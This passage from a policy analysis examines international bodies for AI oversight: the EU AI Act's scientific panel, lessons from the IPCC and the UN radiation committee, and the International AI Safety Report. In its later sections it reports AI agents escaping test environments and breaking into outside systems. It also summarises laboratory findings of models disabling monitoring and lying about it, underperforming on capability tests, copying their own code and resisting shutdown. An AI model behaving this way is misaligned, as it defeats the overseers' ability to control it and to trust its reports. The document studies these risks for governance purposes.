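A body can also have a legal position of its own. It may have a mandate, legal personality, or the power to start a formal procedure, or its findings may carry weight as evidence in court. It acquires each of these in a different way.

A mandate is a task that states formally assign. They can assign it in a treaty, as they did for the ICRC, and bind themselves in the same treaty to cooperate. A treaty mandate takes years to negotiate and ratify, but a single government cannot easily remove it. The UN General Assembly can create a mandate much faster by voting for a resolution, but the resolution cannot force a company to hand over test results, and a later Assembly can change or end the mandate.

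The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) got its mandate without a treaty. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, decided to create it, and the General Assembly endorsed their decision in December 1988. The IPCC's present authority owes much more to the assessments it has produced since then than to that mandate.

Legal personality is easier to get under national law than under international law. Anyone can found a Swiss association by adopting written statutes with a few other people, and the association can then hire staff, own property and sign contracts. International legal personality usually comes from a founding treaty, although courts sometimes infer it. In 1949 the ICJ held that the UN had legal personality, even though the UN Charter did not say so, because member states had given the UN tasks it could not perform without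 it. Lawyers apply similar reasoning to the ICRC, based on the tasks that treaties give it.

There is also a middle route in Switzerland, where the government may grant privileges and immunities to some international bodies that no treaty created. Gavi, a vaccine alliance organised as a Swiss foundation, obtained them in 2009. A new AI body in Geneva could apply for the same treatment without waiting for the United States and China to agree. The privileges would apply only in Switzerland, so they would protect the body's archives there, but it would need an agreement with the United States to protect its inspectors in California.

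### Weight in court

To carry weight in court, a scientific body has to produce work that opposing parties accept and judges then use, as the IPCC did. A resolution can't give it that weight.

The General Assembly asked the ICJ in March 2023 what obligations states have to protect the climate and what legal consequences they face if they cause significant harm. In November 2024 the judges took the unusual step of meeting privately with the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, and eight other climate scientists. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* quotes the Court as saying it wanted to better understand the IPCC's key findings. On 23 July 2025 all 15 judges agreed on the opinion.

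In the text that the United Nations published, the Court says it will "rely primarily" on the IPCC's reports and records the participants' agreement that these are "the best available science" on climate change. The praise comes from the governments and organisations that took part, and the Court adopts it as common ground. Those participants had very different interests. Russia, Kuwait and the United States sent representatives to the hearings, as did Tuvalu and Kiribati, which rising seas may make uninhabitable.

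The Court then used the reports for facts that it would have struggled to establish on its own. It accepted their findings that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming", that between 3.3 and 3.6 billion people are highly vulnerable to climate change, and that heat has already caused deaths in every region. It also kept the IPCC's labels for the scientists' confidence in each finding. Using the reports allowed the judges to concentrate on the legal questions.

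Nobody contested the reports, probably in part because governments review the IPCC's summaries line by line before publication. A state that took part in this review would look foolish if it told a court that the science was unsound. An AI body might therefore have to involve governments in its work to gain the same weight, which would make it somewhat slower and less independent.

An AI body might also have to give up some secrecy. The IPCC's scientists work from published research and could explain it to the judges, whereas ICRC delegates never testify. If the AI body learned about a dangerous system under a promise of confidentiality, it could not offer that information as evidence. It could publish general assessments that courts might use and keep its visits to companies confidential, but it would have to separate the two carefully.

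The climate opinion does not bind anyone. An ICJ judgment binds the states that are parties to a dispute because they have consented to let the Court decide it. Advisory proceedings have no parties. A UN body asks a legal question, and under its Statute the Court "may give" an answer. If that answer bound every state, the General Assembly could use a majority vote to subject a government to a binding ruling without its consent.

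Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* says the opinion still carries substantial legal, political and moral weight. The treaties and customary rules that the Court interpreted do bind states, and later judges will usually follow its interpretation. In 2021, for example, a chamber of the UN's law of the sea tribunal relied on an earlier ICJ opinion about the Chagos Islands when it let Mauritius's case against the Maldives go ahead.

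The ICJ could give a similar opinion on AI, but the ICRC or a private institute could not request one. Under the UN Charter, only the General Assembly, the Security Council and UN bodies authorised by the Assembly may do so, and the authorised bodies may ask only about their own field. In 1996 the ICJ refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons in war was legal, because it judged the question fell outside the organisation's work. The climate opinion took 28 months from request to answer, which would be far too slow for dealing with an escaped AI agent.

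### The power to raise an alarm in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act gives a group of scientists the power to start a formal procedure. Article 68 provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, and Article 90 allows the panel to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

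artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes two grounds for an alert. The panel may have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Or it may suspect that a model meets the Act's test for "systemic risk", which depends mainly on how capable the model is. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. After an alert, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model or require the company to act.

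The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks from when it considers the alert complete to decide whether to take measures. If it decides to take none, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for information, but not when it closes an alert. The regulation also does not explicitly require anyone to publish an alert.

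The Commission appointed the members in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one country. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 11 members from elsewhere, including two Americans and one Chinese national. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës of Belgium.

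The rules on conflicts of interest are fairly strict. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare any interest, their own or a close relative's, that others might reasonably see as compromising. The ban covers current ties, so former employees of AI companies can serve. One member, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Excluding such people would probably deprive the panel of knowledge it needs, since few others have seen how a leading company makes safety decisions.

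The panel is less independent of the Commission, which chooses the members and appoints the chair on the members' recommendation. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre supply the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. But the members may start work on an alert on their own initiative, and the Act forbids them to take instructions from anyone.

Access to secret information also depends on the AI Office. A rapporteur, the member leading a task, can ask the Commission to demand documents from a company if at least 20 members agree, but must show that the task would be impossible without the documents. The Office may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate, and must take account of trade secrets. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may see what the company supplies. If the evidence for an alert came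 from such documents, most of the 31 members voting for it would have to trust colleagues who had read them. This restriction may satisfy companies, but it could make a majority hard to reach if members are cautious.

### What the panel has done so far

The panel had a serious case within months. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and then sent formal requests for information.

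The panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, after the first requests had gone out, and then contributed questions to further requests that the AI Office sent to the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to account for every instance in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed. The Commission's account runs to 23 November and mentions no qualified alert. There is no other sign of one, though one could exist without the public knowing because alerts travel through a secure channel. An alert would have added little, because the AI Office was already investigating.

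The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubt about whether the Act applies to models that escape from tests. If those lawyers are right, the panel's alarm may not cover a system that escapes before its developer puts it on the market, when a warning would be most useful.

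### Whether a regional body can be neutral

The panel might well be neutral between companies, since none of its members currently works for any of them and the same rules apply to American, Chinese and French firms. Its neutrality between governments is more doubtful, because it exists to support the enforcement of EU law, mostly against American companies, and the Commission may fine those companies partly on its advice.

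The EU is also openly on one side of a dispute with the United States. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises reporting that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance, while President Trump dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". In a November letter, several campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to enforce the AI Act fully and argued that this would benefit European companies (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An American official who suspects that European safety rules are really industrial policy could quote that letter, even though the panel did not write it.

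The world trusts the ICRC even though its governing members are all from one country, but that country, Switzerland, does not regulate or fine the armies whose prisoners ICRC delegates visit. A regional body could come closer to that position if its parent government had no rules to enforce and no industry to promote, but the EU has both. The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety, which suggests that it does not expect its own panel to fill that role.

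The power to send alerts would be worth copying elsewhere. If the United States and China each let the same group, independent of both governments, send formal warnings to their regulators, and promised to answer within two weeks, that group could raise an alarm in both countries without a new treaty.

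## What do the climate panel and the UN radiation committee show?

The judges in the climate case could rely on the IPCC's reports because governments had already accepted them. Governments accept the reports because they take part in almost every stage of the IPCC's work, but their involvement adds years to the process and weakens the wording. The United Nations had used another model in the 1950s, when it asked scientists from rival nuclear powers to study radioactive fallout. They agreed on a report about two and a half years later.

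### How the IPCC writes an assessment

Volunteer scientists review the published literature for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. They summarise it in three long reports, on the physical climate, the effects of climate change and ways to cut emissions, followed by a shorter synthesis. The cycle takes roughly six years.

Governments start a cycle by agreeing to repeat the assessment and electing a bureau of scientists to lead it. Experts and officials then meet to plan the reports, and governments approve an outline of chapter titles and bullet points. *New assessment cycle* describes the politics behind this outline. A government can probably keep a subject out of a report most easily by keeping it out of the outline.

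Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors, and the bureau chooses among them. The drafts go through three reviews: one by experts, one by experts and governments together, and one in which governments comment on the summary for policymakers. An older version of the rules, the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, set eight weeks as the normal length of the expert review. For the 2007 report on the effects of climate change, 1,181 experts and 41 governments sent in more than 40,000 comments.

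The last stage is unusual. Delegates meet for about a week and must reach consensus on every sentence of the summary. They often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens, according to *Politics of approval*. The scientists are in the room and can refuse wording that their chapters don't support.

Governments "accept" the chapters as a whole instead of editing them in this way. The IPCC (2021) explains that accepting the chapters means agreeing that they give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. After that, apart from small editorial corrections, the authors may change a chapter only to make it consistent with the approved summary, and they must list these changes in writing. The published list lets outsiders check what changed, though it looks odd that diplomats' edits to the summary can lead to changes in chapters written by scientists.

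### What approval buys and what it costs

A government that has approved a summary cannot easily disown it later. De Pryck argues in *Governmental approval* that governments' sense of ownership builds from the moment they decide to produce a report, not only in the final session.

Government approval weakens the wording, though sometimes only for a while. At a meeting in Madrid in 1995, the scientists' draft described an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and after a long argument the delegates settled on "discernible". The change did little harm, because the evidence was still new and the weaker word described it fairly. In 2021 the same procedure produced a summary that called human influence on warming "unequivocal", and Saudi Arabia approved it along with the other governments.

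Deleting text from a summary does more harm than softening its adjectives. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the climate panel's 2014 report on cutting emissions, complained publicly that governments had removed almost three-quarters of the corresponding section of the summary. Delegates had cut whatever made any one government uncomfortable. They left the chapter itself intact, but few ministers read the full chapters.

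Suppose an AI panel worked the same way, and its draft reported that models from two named companies had resisted being shut down in tests. The companies' home government could ask the panel to remove the names, and then the description of the tests. The final report might mention only "challenges with some systems".

The IPCC also cannot call for a rule, because its rulebook requires reports to be "neutral with respect to policy" (Keating 2026, *Q&A*). Its findings can still lead to rules that others write. Keating notes that analysts credit its 2013 and 2014 reports with informing the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C.

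### The mistake about Himalayan glaciers

The 2007 report on the effects of climate change said that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035. This was physically implausible, since the larger glaciers are hundreds of metres thick. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine interview. Reviewers had queried the passage, but it was not corrected.

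The IPCC then handled the criticism badly. India's environment ministry published a paper in 2009 that disputed the rapid melting, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010.

The sentence was in a chapter, not the summary, so no delegate had ever debated it. Line-by-line approval can catch errors only in the text that governments review, and they mostly look for political problems, so a wrong date for some glaciers would have concerned few of them.

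The IPCC and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. In its report of 31 August 2010 (Hicks and Ward, *IPCC report writing process*), the council judged the process successful overall but asked for stricter handling of unpublished sources, a policy on conflicts of interest and firmer checks that authors respond to reviewers. Governments revised the procedures in Kampala in November 2011 (IPCC, 2011), and the IPCC's rules now include a protocol for dealing with possible errors.

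The mistake damaged the IPCC's reputation, though the outside review probably limited the damage. An AI panel would make mistakes too, and powerful companies would be looking for them. The panel would benefit from adopting a protocol for handling errors before its first report, and from agreeing in advance who would investigate if something went badly wrong.

### A ten-month disagreement

The climate panel's current cycle began in July 2023, and governments agreed in January 2024 to publish its synthesis report in 2029. They have still not agreed when to publish the three main reports. They disagree about whether the reports should be ready for 2028, when governments will review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement.

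Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, saying that a slower schedule would make the science more rigorous, ease the burden of reviewing drafts and let more countries take part.

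This argument has some merit. Bomzan (2026) points out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that the IPCC authors were chosen only in August 2025 and that the technical phase of the 2028 exercise ends in June of that year. But Saudi Arabia and Russia also sell a great deal of oil and gas and might prefer governments to set their next targets without new reports, so an outsider can't easily tell whether their reason for delay is scientific or commercial.

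The two sides are only ten months apart. Bomzan lists the four options considered at a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026. The fastest would finish the last report in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029. Governments failed to agree at that meeting, for the sixth time in nearly three years.

The dispute then spread to the budget, because some countries thought particular budgets favoured particular timetables. At an online meeting in December, governments agreed a partial budget for 2027. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called it a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the talks. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries had managed to take part, after more than thirty had warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections. Governments postponed the timetable talks again, to a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon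 Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

Consensus gives a summary its authority, but it also lets a few governments stop the panel from working. A government could slow down an AI panel by objecting to its timetable, without disputing any of its findings.

### The United States steps away

In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from a long list of international bodies, including the IPCC (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal explains that there is no formal way to leave the IPCC, because any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part. A government that wants to leave can only stop attending meetings, nominating authors and contributing money.

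The American government had already begun to do this. In March 2025 it missed a plenary session for the first time since the IPCC's founding in 1988. It nominated no authors for the current cycle and paid nothing in 2025, although it had provided about 30% of voluntary contributions over the panel's history. In March 2026, IISD's *Amid financial pressures IPCC unable to find common ground on AR7 timeline* (2026) reported a warning that the IPCC's trust fund would probably run out soon without more money or spending cuts.

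American scientists have mostly stayed. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from American institutions across the three reports. They came in through other channels, and philanthropies have helped pay for their travel. But the IPCC has lost the American government's consent, which line-by-line approval exists to secure. If the United States does not approve the next summaries, a future American official can dismiss them without embarrassment.

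A lack of American cooperation would matter even more for a report on advanced AI, which could miss most of the evidence. The IPCC can still cover the climate without the United States, because satellites and weather stations will go on measuring it.

### How rival scientists agreed about fallout

From 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded hundreds of nuclear weapons in the open air. Wind spread the radioactive debris around the world, including strontium-90, which gets into people's bones through grain and milk. Governments often played down the danger. After a very large American test in 1954, Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said the fallout was far below any harmful level (Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager, 2025, *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation*).

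The UN General Assembly set up the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) on 3 December 1955 (UN General Assembly, *Effects of Atomic Radiation*, 1958). Fifteen governments each named a scientist to represent them. The members included the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, as well as countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, India and Sweden. The idea came from the United States, which was then resisting calls to stop nuclear testing, so the committee did not begin as a disinterested project.

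Governments sent in their measurements, and the scientists compared them. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1011th Meeting* (1958), a record of the debate on the radiation committee's first report, shows how much came from one side. The American delegate said the United States had helped set up 94 monitoring facilities in 14 countries, analysed about 25,000 samples and supplied about a fifth of the papers. India's delegate complained that the data came mainly from a few countries and were far too sparse for worldwide averages. Countries had also reported quite different values for strontium-90.

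But fallout landed in every country, so Swedish scientists could measure what fell on Sweden without asking the United States or the Soviet Union for data. If a nuclear power had reported false figures, its neighbours might have noticed. Small countries therefore had a way to check large ones that nobody has for AI.

The UN radiation committee adopted its report unanimously in June 1958. Its members did not know whether very small doses of radiation cause cancer or whether doses below some threshold are harmless. They estimated the number of leukaemia cases from nuclear testing under both assumptions instead of voting on which was right. The estimate was zero if there was a threshold. American and Soviet scientists could therefore both sign the report without giving up their own views.

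Members of the UN radiation committee did vote on policy. The Soviet member wanted the report to call for an immediate end to nuclear tests. The majority refused because they considered such decisions outside the committee's task, but they printed the Soviet wording and an Indian proposal in a footnote. Sweden's delegate told the UN that this disagreement was mostly about the committee's terms of reference and did not affect its agreement on the science.

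Each government then emphasised the parts of the report that suited it. The Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, used it to claim that continued testing could cause 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within a generation. The American delegate drew attention to the "wide margins of uncertainty". Still, both were arguing from the same document, which was an improvement on 1954.

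Historians have become more critical of this record. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), once praised the committee's reports as impartial and dispassionate, praise that Lindee and colleagues call hyperbolic. They argue that political and industrial interests shaped the assessment of radiation risks, that nuclear powers kept important information secret and that the people exposed usually had little say. Governments appointed the committee's members, so it was never independent. Any neutrality it had came from including rival governments, and this worked only for facts that none of them could hide.

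### Did the committee bring about the test ban?

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The UN Information Service (2006) says that UNSCEAR's reports of 1958 and 1962 "laid the scientific grounds" for the treaty. A UN office has an obvious reason to credit a UN committee, but some evidence supports the claim. For example, in November 1958 the UN General Assembly draft resolution *The Discontinuance of Atomic and Hydrogen Weapons Tests* (1958) cited the 1958 report as confirming widespread concern about radiation.

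A rival explanation is that leaving underground tests out of the ban removed a dispute over inspections. The three powers had been discussing a ban on all tests, but inspections were needed chiefly for underground ones, which are hard to tell apart from earthquakes at a distance. According to an IAEA history, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, indicated in December 1962 that he might accept two or three inspections a year, but the talks still stalled over the issue. The Cuban missile crisis that October had also given Khrushchev and President Kennedy a reason to want some kind of agreement.

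The two explanations fit together fairly well. The dispute over inspections explains why the treaty allowed underground tests. Fear of fallout explains why anyone thought a partial ban was worth signing, even though both sides could go on developing weapons underground. Higuchi argues in *Political Fallout* that the treaty began as an arms-control measure and took on a second purpose, protecting the environment.

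UNSCEAR was only partly responsible for that fear. The US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Medical Research Council had published their own reports in 1956, and the chemist Linus Pauling had collected thousands of scientists' signatures against testing. UNSCEAR added a report signed by both Soviet and American scientists, which made it harder for either government to dismiss the danger as the other side's propaganda, though the treaty still took another five years.

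### A proposal for an AI version

In October 2023, a few days before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, seven prominent people suggested a body like the IPCC for AI. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) described a panel that would regularly assess what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving and what risks they pose. It would also estimate when AI might reach particular technical milestones.

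The panel would cover only safety and security, and it would have no power to regulate or make policy. Its staff would be experts from around the world, including some from companies. It would protect trade secrets so that companies would be comfortable sharing detailed information with it. It would also help to create agreed ways of measuring things where none existed.

Suleyman and colleagues took inspiration from the IPCC but did not adopt its procedure. They wanted a panel that governments would trust and that kept politics at a distance. They left its funding and governance for later discussion and did not settle whether governments would approve its findings and so be bound by them.

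Among the people proposing the panel, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei ran AI companies, and Eric Schmidt had been chief executive of Google. Their contacts might help persuade companies to share information. But the panel would have to work hard to earn a reputation for neutrality, as would a panel on tobacco proposed by cigarette executives.

### Would an IPCC for AI work?

The most obvious objection is that the IPCC is slow. Its present cycle will take six years if nothing else delays it, and an AI system can become obsolete within a year. The IPCC can work faster on a narrow question. In December 2015, governments asked for a special report on 1.5°C of warming, and it came out in October 2018. But an assessment of AI that took almost three years would describe systems that few people still used.

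Defenders of the idea can reply that most of the slowness comes from practices an AI panel need not copy. It could publish short updates on single questions, such as whether current models can evade shutdown, instead of full surveys of the literature. It could also do without line-by-line approval, as the UN's new scientific panel on AI does. This reply is good but incomplete, because a government that never approved a report has not agreed to it and is free to ignore it. It is therefore very hard for a panel to produce a report quickly and also bind governments to its findings.

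It might do both in different documents. Experts could publish updates every few months in their own names, and governments could approve a page of perhaps ten sentences every two years. Agreeing on even ten sentences would be difficult. But if the United States and China both approved a sentence acknowledging that developers could not yet guarantee control of their most capable systems, it would matter more than several hundred pages that neither government had read.

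Access to evidence is a harder problem, because any critic can look up the research that IPCC authors use, but AI companies decide who sees theirs. Suleyman and colleagues respond by promising to protect trade secrets. The ICRC's experience in prisons suggests that confidentiality can help a body gain access. But readers of the panel's report would then have to trust findings that outsiders could not check, and delegates could hardly approve a summary line by line without being allowed to see the documents it was based on.

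The fallout committee offers a partial solution to this problem. It relied on measurements that countries could make themselves, and outsiders can also gather some evidence about AI. Anyone can test a model after its release, and Hugging Face presumably had its own records of the break-in by an OpenAI agent. A panel could start with such evidence and publicly name the companies that had refused to supply the rest. It would still learn about many dangers only after a system had left the laboratory, which may be too late for loss of control.

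The third objection is that AI has no long record of measurements. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide continuously on a mountain in Hawaii since 1958 and have thermometer readings from the nineteenth century. AI researchers have a few years of scores on tests that they keep replacing because models learn to pass them. Nobody has data on AI catastrophes, because none has happened.

UNSCEAR didn't have a long record either. Its first report used a few years of patchy data, gave very wide ranges and included the possibility that low doses did no harm. Within six months, according to Sweden's delegate, new research had cast doubt on one of the report's central assumptions. The report was still useful, and the committee's existence gave governments a reason to collect better data. An AI panel could start in a similar way by publishing the same counts every year, such as how often models break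 out of test environments.

The comparison fails in one important way, because no one has yet observed a catastrophic loss of control of AI. The radiation scientists knew what high doses did to people from studying the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they were arguing about how far the harm extended to low doses. An AI panel would have no such evidence to start from. It could be fairly confident in reporting what AI systems had done, but much less confident about what they might do next. If its members disagreed about the chance of a catastrophe, they would do better to publish the competing estimates with the reasons for each, as the committee did with leukaemia, than to negotiate a single number that none of them believed.

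## How independent is the International AI Safety Report?

In October 2023, Suleyman and colleagues proposed a panel, and something close to it existed within weeks. The International AI Safety Report, or Safety Report, reviews research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how to prevent it. No government has to approve its text, so its writers can work much faster than the IPCC's. But a government that dislikes the text can truthfully say it never agreed to it.

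### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 edition

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 29 countries, including the United States and China, agreed there to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which records the agreement, says the report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Britain promised to supply the secretariat and chose Yoshua Bengio as chair. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

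Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out the following January. By October Bengio had decided that one edition a year was too slow. The first of two short updates, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), explained that significant changes could happen within months and sometimes weeks. It covered new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, hacking and human oversight. Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025) followed in November and dealt with safeguards. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

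Nobody seems to have announced a third full edition. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said that Britain would provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed" and that Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025. He then chaired the 2026 edition too, and he now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. The long-term home has not been found. In March 2026 the government still described Britain as the secretariat, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

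### Who decides what

The chair decides the report's scope, picks the writers and settles the final wording, under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Those rules formally covered only the first report, but the 2026 edition describes much the same arrangement, in which the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content and the chair bears ultimate responsibility for it.

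A team of 33 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a combined draft then went to senior academics, companies, civil society groups and the Expert Advisory Panel. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members, but the panel gave "technical feedback only", so it could not block a sentence. Under the 2024 rules, a member who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix, much as the UN radiation committee printed the Soviet call for an end to nuclear tests.

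Many members of the advisory panel aren't independent of their governments. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a membership list from that July, shows that about half of the countries' nominees worked for a government or advised a minister. Türkiye nominated the official in charge of EU and foreign relations at its industry ministry. Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony, while Brazil, China and India chose professors. According to the list, members will also "share and promote" the findings at home, which is odd because they are supposed to criticise the drafts.

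Officials and companies had no veto over the 2025 edition, but they commented on the draft, and the writers changed the text where they saw a need. The UK government's claim that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" is therefore too strong. The IPCC publishes review comments and its authors' replies, but the Safety Report does not appear to do so. Outsiders therefore can't tell what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI, which all reviewed the 2026 edition, asked the writers to change.

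### What Britain controls

The British state owns the copyright in the 2026 edition, and questions about it go to an address at Britain's technology department. But the edition carries an open licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it, so the government could not stop others from republishing a chapter if a minister later regretted it.

The secretariat gives Britain more practical influence. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report says the secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff from that institute and five from Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio works. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the chair on whom to appoint as writers, collects the advisory panel's comments and coordinates the edits. A government could quietly influence the text through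 how its staff summarised an awkward comment or whom they suggested as writers. There is no sign that Britain has done this.

Britain isn't a disinterested host, though. The March 2026 answer that mentions the secretariat also says Britain works with others "to advance UK interests and support economic growth", and cites a technology deal with the United States as one example. The ICRC also depends on governments for money, but its own Assembly hires its staff. The Safety Report would be harder to suspect of bias if it had a small permanent secretariat, paid for by several countries and answerable only to the chair.

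### How the 2026 edition treats loss of control

Loss of control is a good test of how the writers handle contested evidence, because experts disagree sharply about it. Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. They report that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others disagree because they think AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report cites several works on each side and gives no probability of its own.

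It also explains what the two sides disagree about. For humans to lose control, an AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computers or a power grid. Someone who expects AI systems to have the ability but doubts they will tend to use it will want different evidence from someone who doubts both.

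The edition treats several laboratory findings as established. When researchers told some models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their release. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what it had been told was its own code. Leading models could often tell that they were being tested, so a developer might miss a dangerous ability before release.

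The International AI Safety Report was much more cautious about what this meant outside the laboratory. It judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. AI agents still lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. But the length of task that agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to the report, the available evidence was not enough to determine whether existing behaviour would become a real danger, or at what point safeguards should become mandatory.

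Part of this assessment was out of date within about six months. The edition considered research published before December 2025, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following summer. Bengio named the same three conditions in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced a UN study of the break-in, and said that "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory". People stopped the agents, so the break-in does not meet the Safety Report's definition of loss of control. The edition had also warned that tests might miss dangerous abilities and that the timing was uncertain, and those warnings have held up better than its description of what AI systems could do.

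### Why the scope became narrower

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environmental effects of AI. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio explained in the foreword that careful analysis is most useful there because uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report would complement the broader work of the UN's panel. The change also brought the report closer to its original mandate, since the Bletchley statement had asked for a "narrowly defined scope".

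The definition is still fairly loose. The 2026 edition has sections on jobs and on people's dependence on chatbots, and neither risk arises only at the frontier. The division of labour with the UN did not last long, because the UN panel chose the Hugging Face break-in for its first short study.

A narrower scope suits a report on catastrophic risk, but it may reduce support for the report. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also wrote a foreword, in which he stresses fair access to data and computing power and says that for the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion. A government with those priorities could reasonably feel that richer countries had chosen which dangers to count. The writers partly address this by stating openly what they left out and who is supposed to cover it.

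### What it means for a country to back the report

Press coverage described the 2026 edition as backed by about 30 countries and international organisations. The edition's disclaimer says that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or of any government that supported its development. Both can be true, because backing means only that a government agreed in 2023 to support the project, or joined later, and nominated somebody to comment on drafts. Some governments also publicise the report. The Australian government's web page, *International AI safety report 2026*, names Australia's nominee and says that independent experts wrote the report, but doesn't say whether the government agrees with them.

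China did not accept that loss of control is a serious risk by nominating a professor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. If another country cited the report against China in a negotiation, China could answer that its nominee had only given technical feedback. It could less easily disown an IPCC summary that it had approved. But no government could weaken the Safety Report's account of models deceiving their testers, or delay publication until after a summit.

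The United States was a member of the advisory panel for the first edition. In July 2025 its nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, and the November update still listed 30 countries on the panel. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists 29, without the United States. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. It is unclear whether the government objected to the content. A month before publication, President Trump had ordered the United States to withdraw from dozens of international bodies, so the decision may have had little to do with the text.

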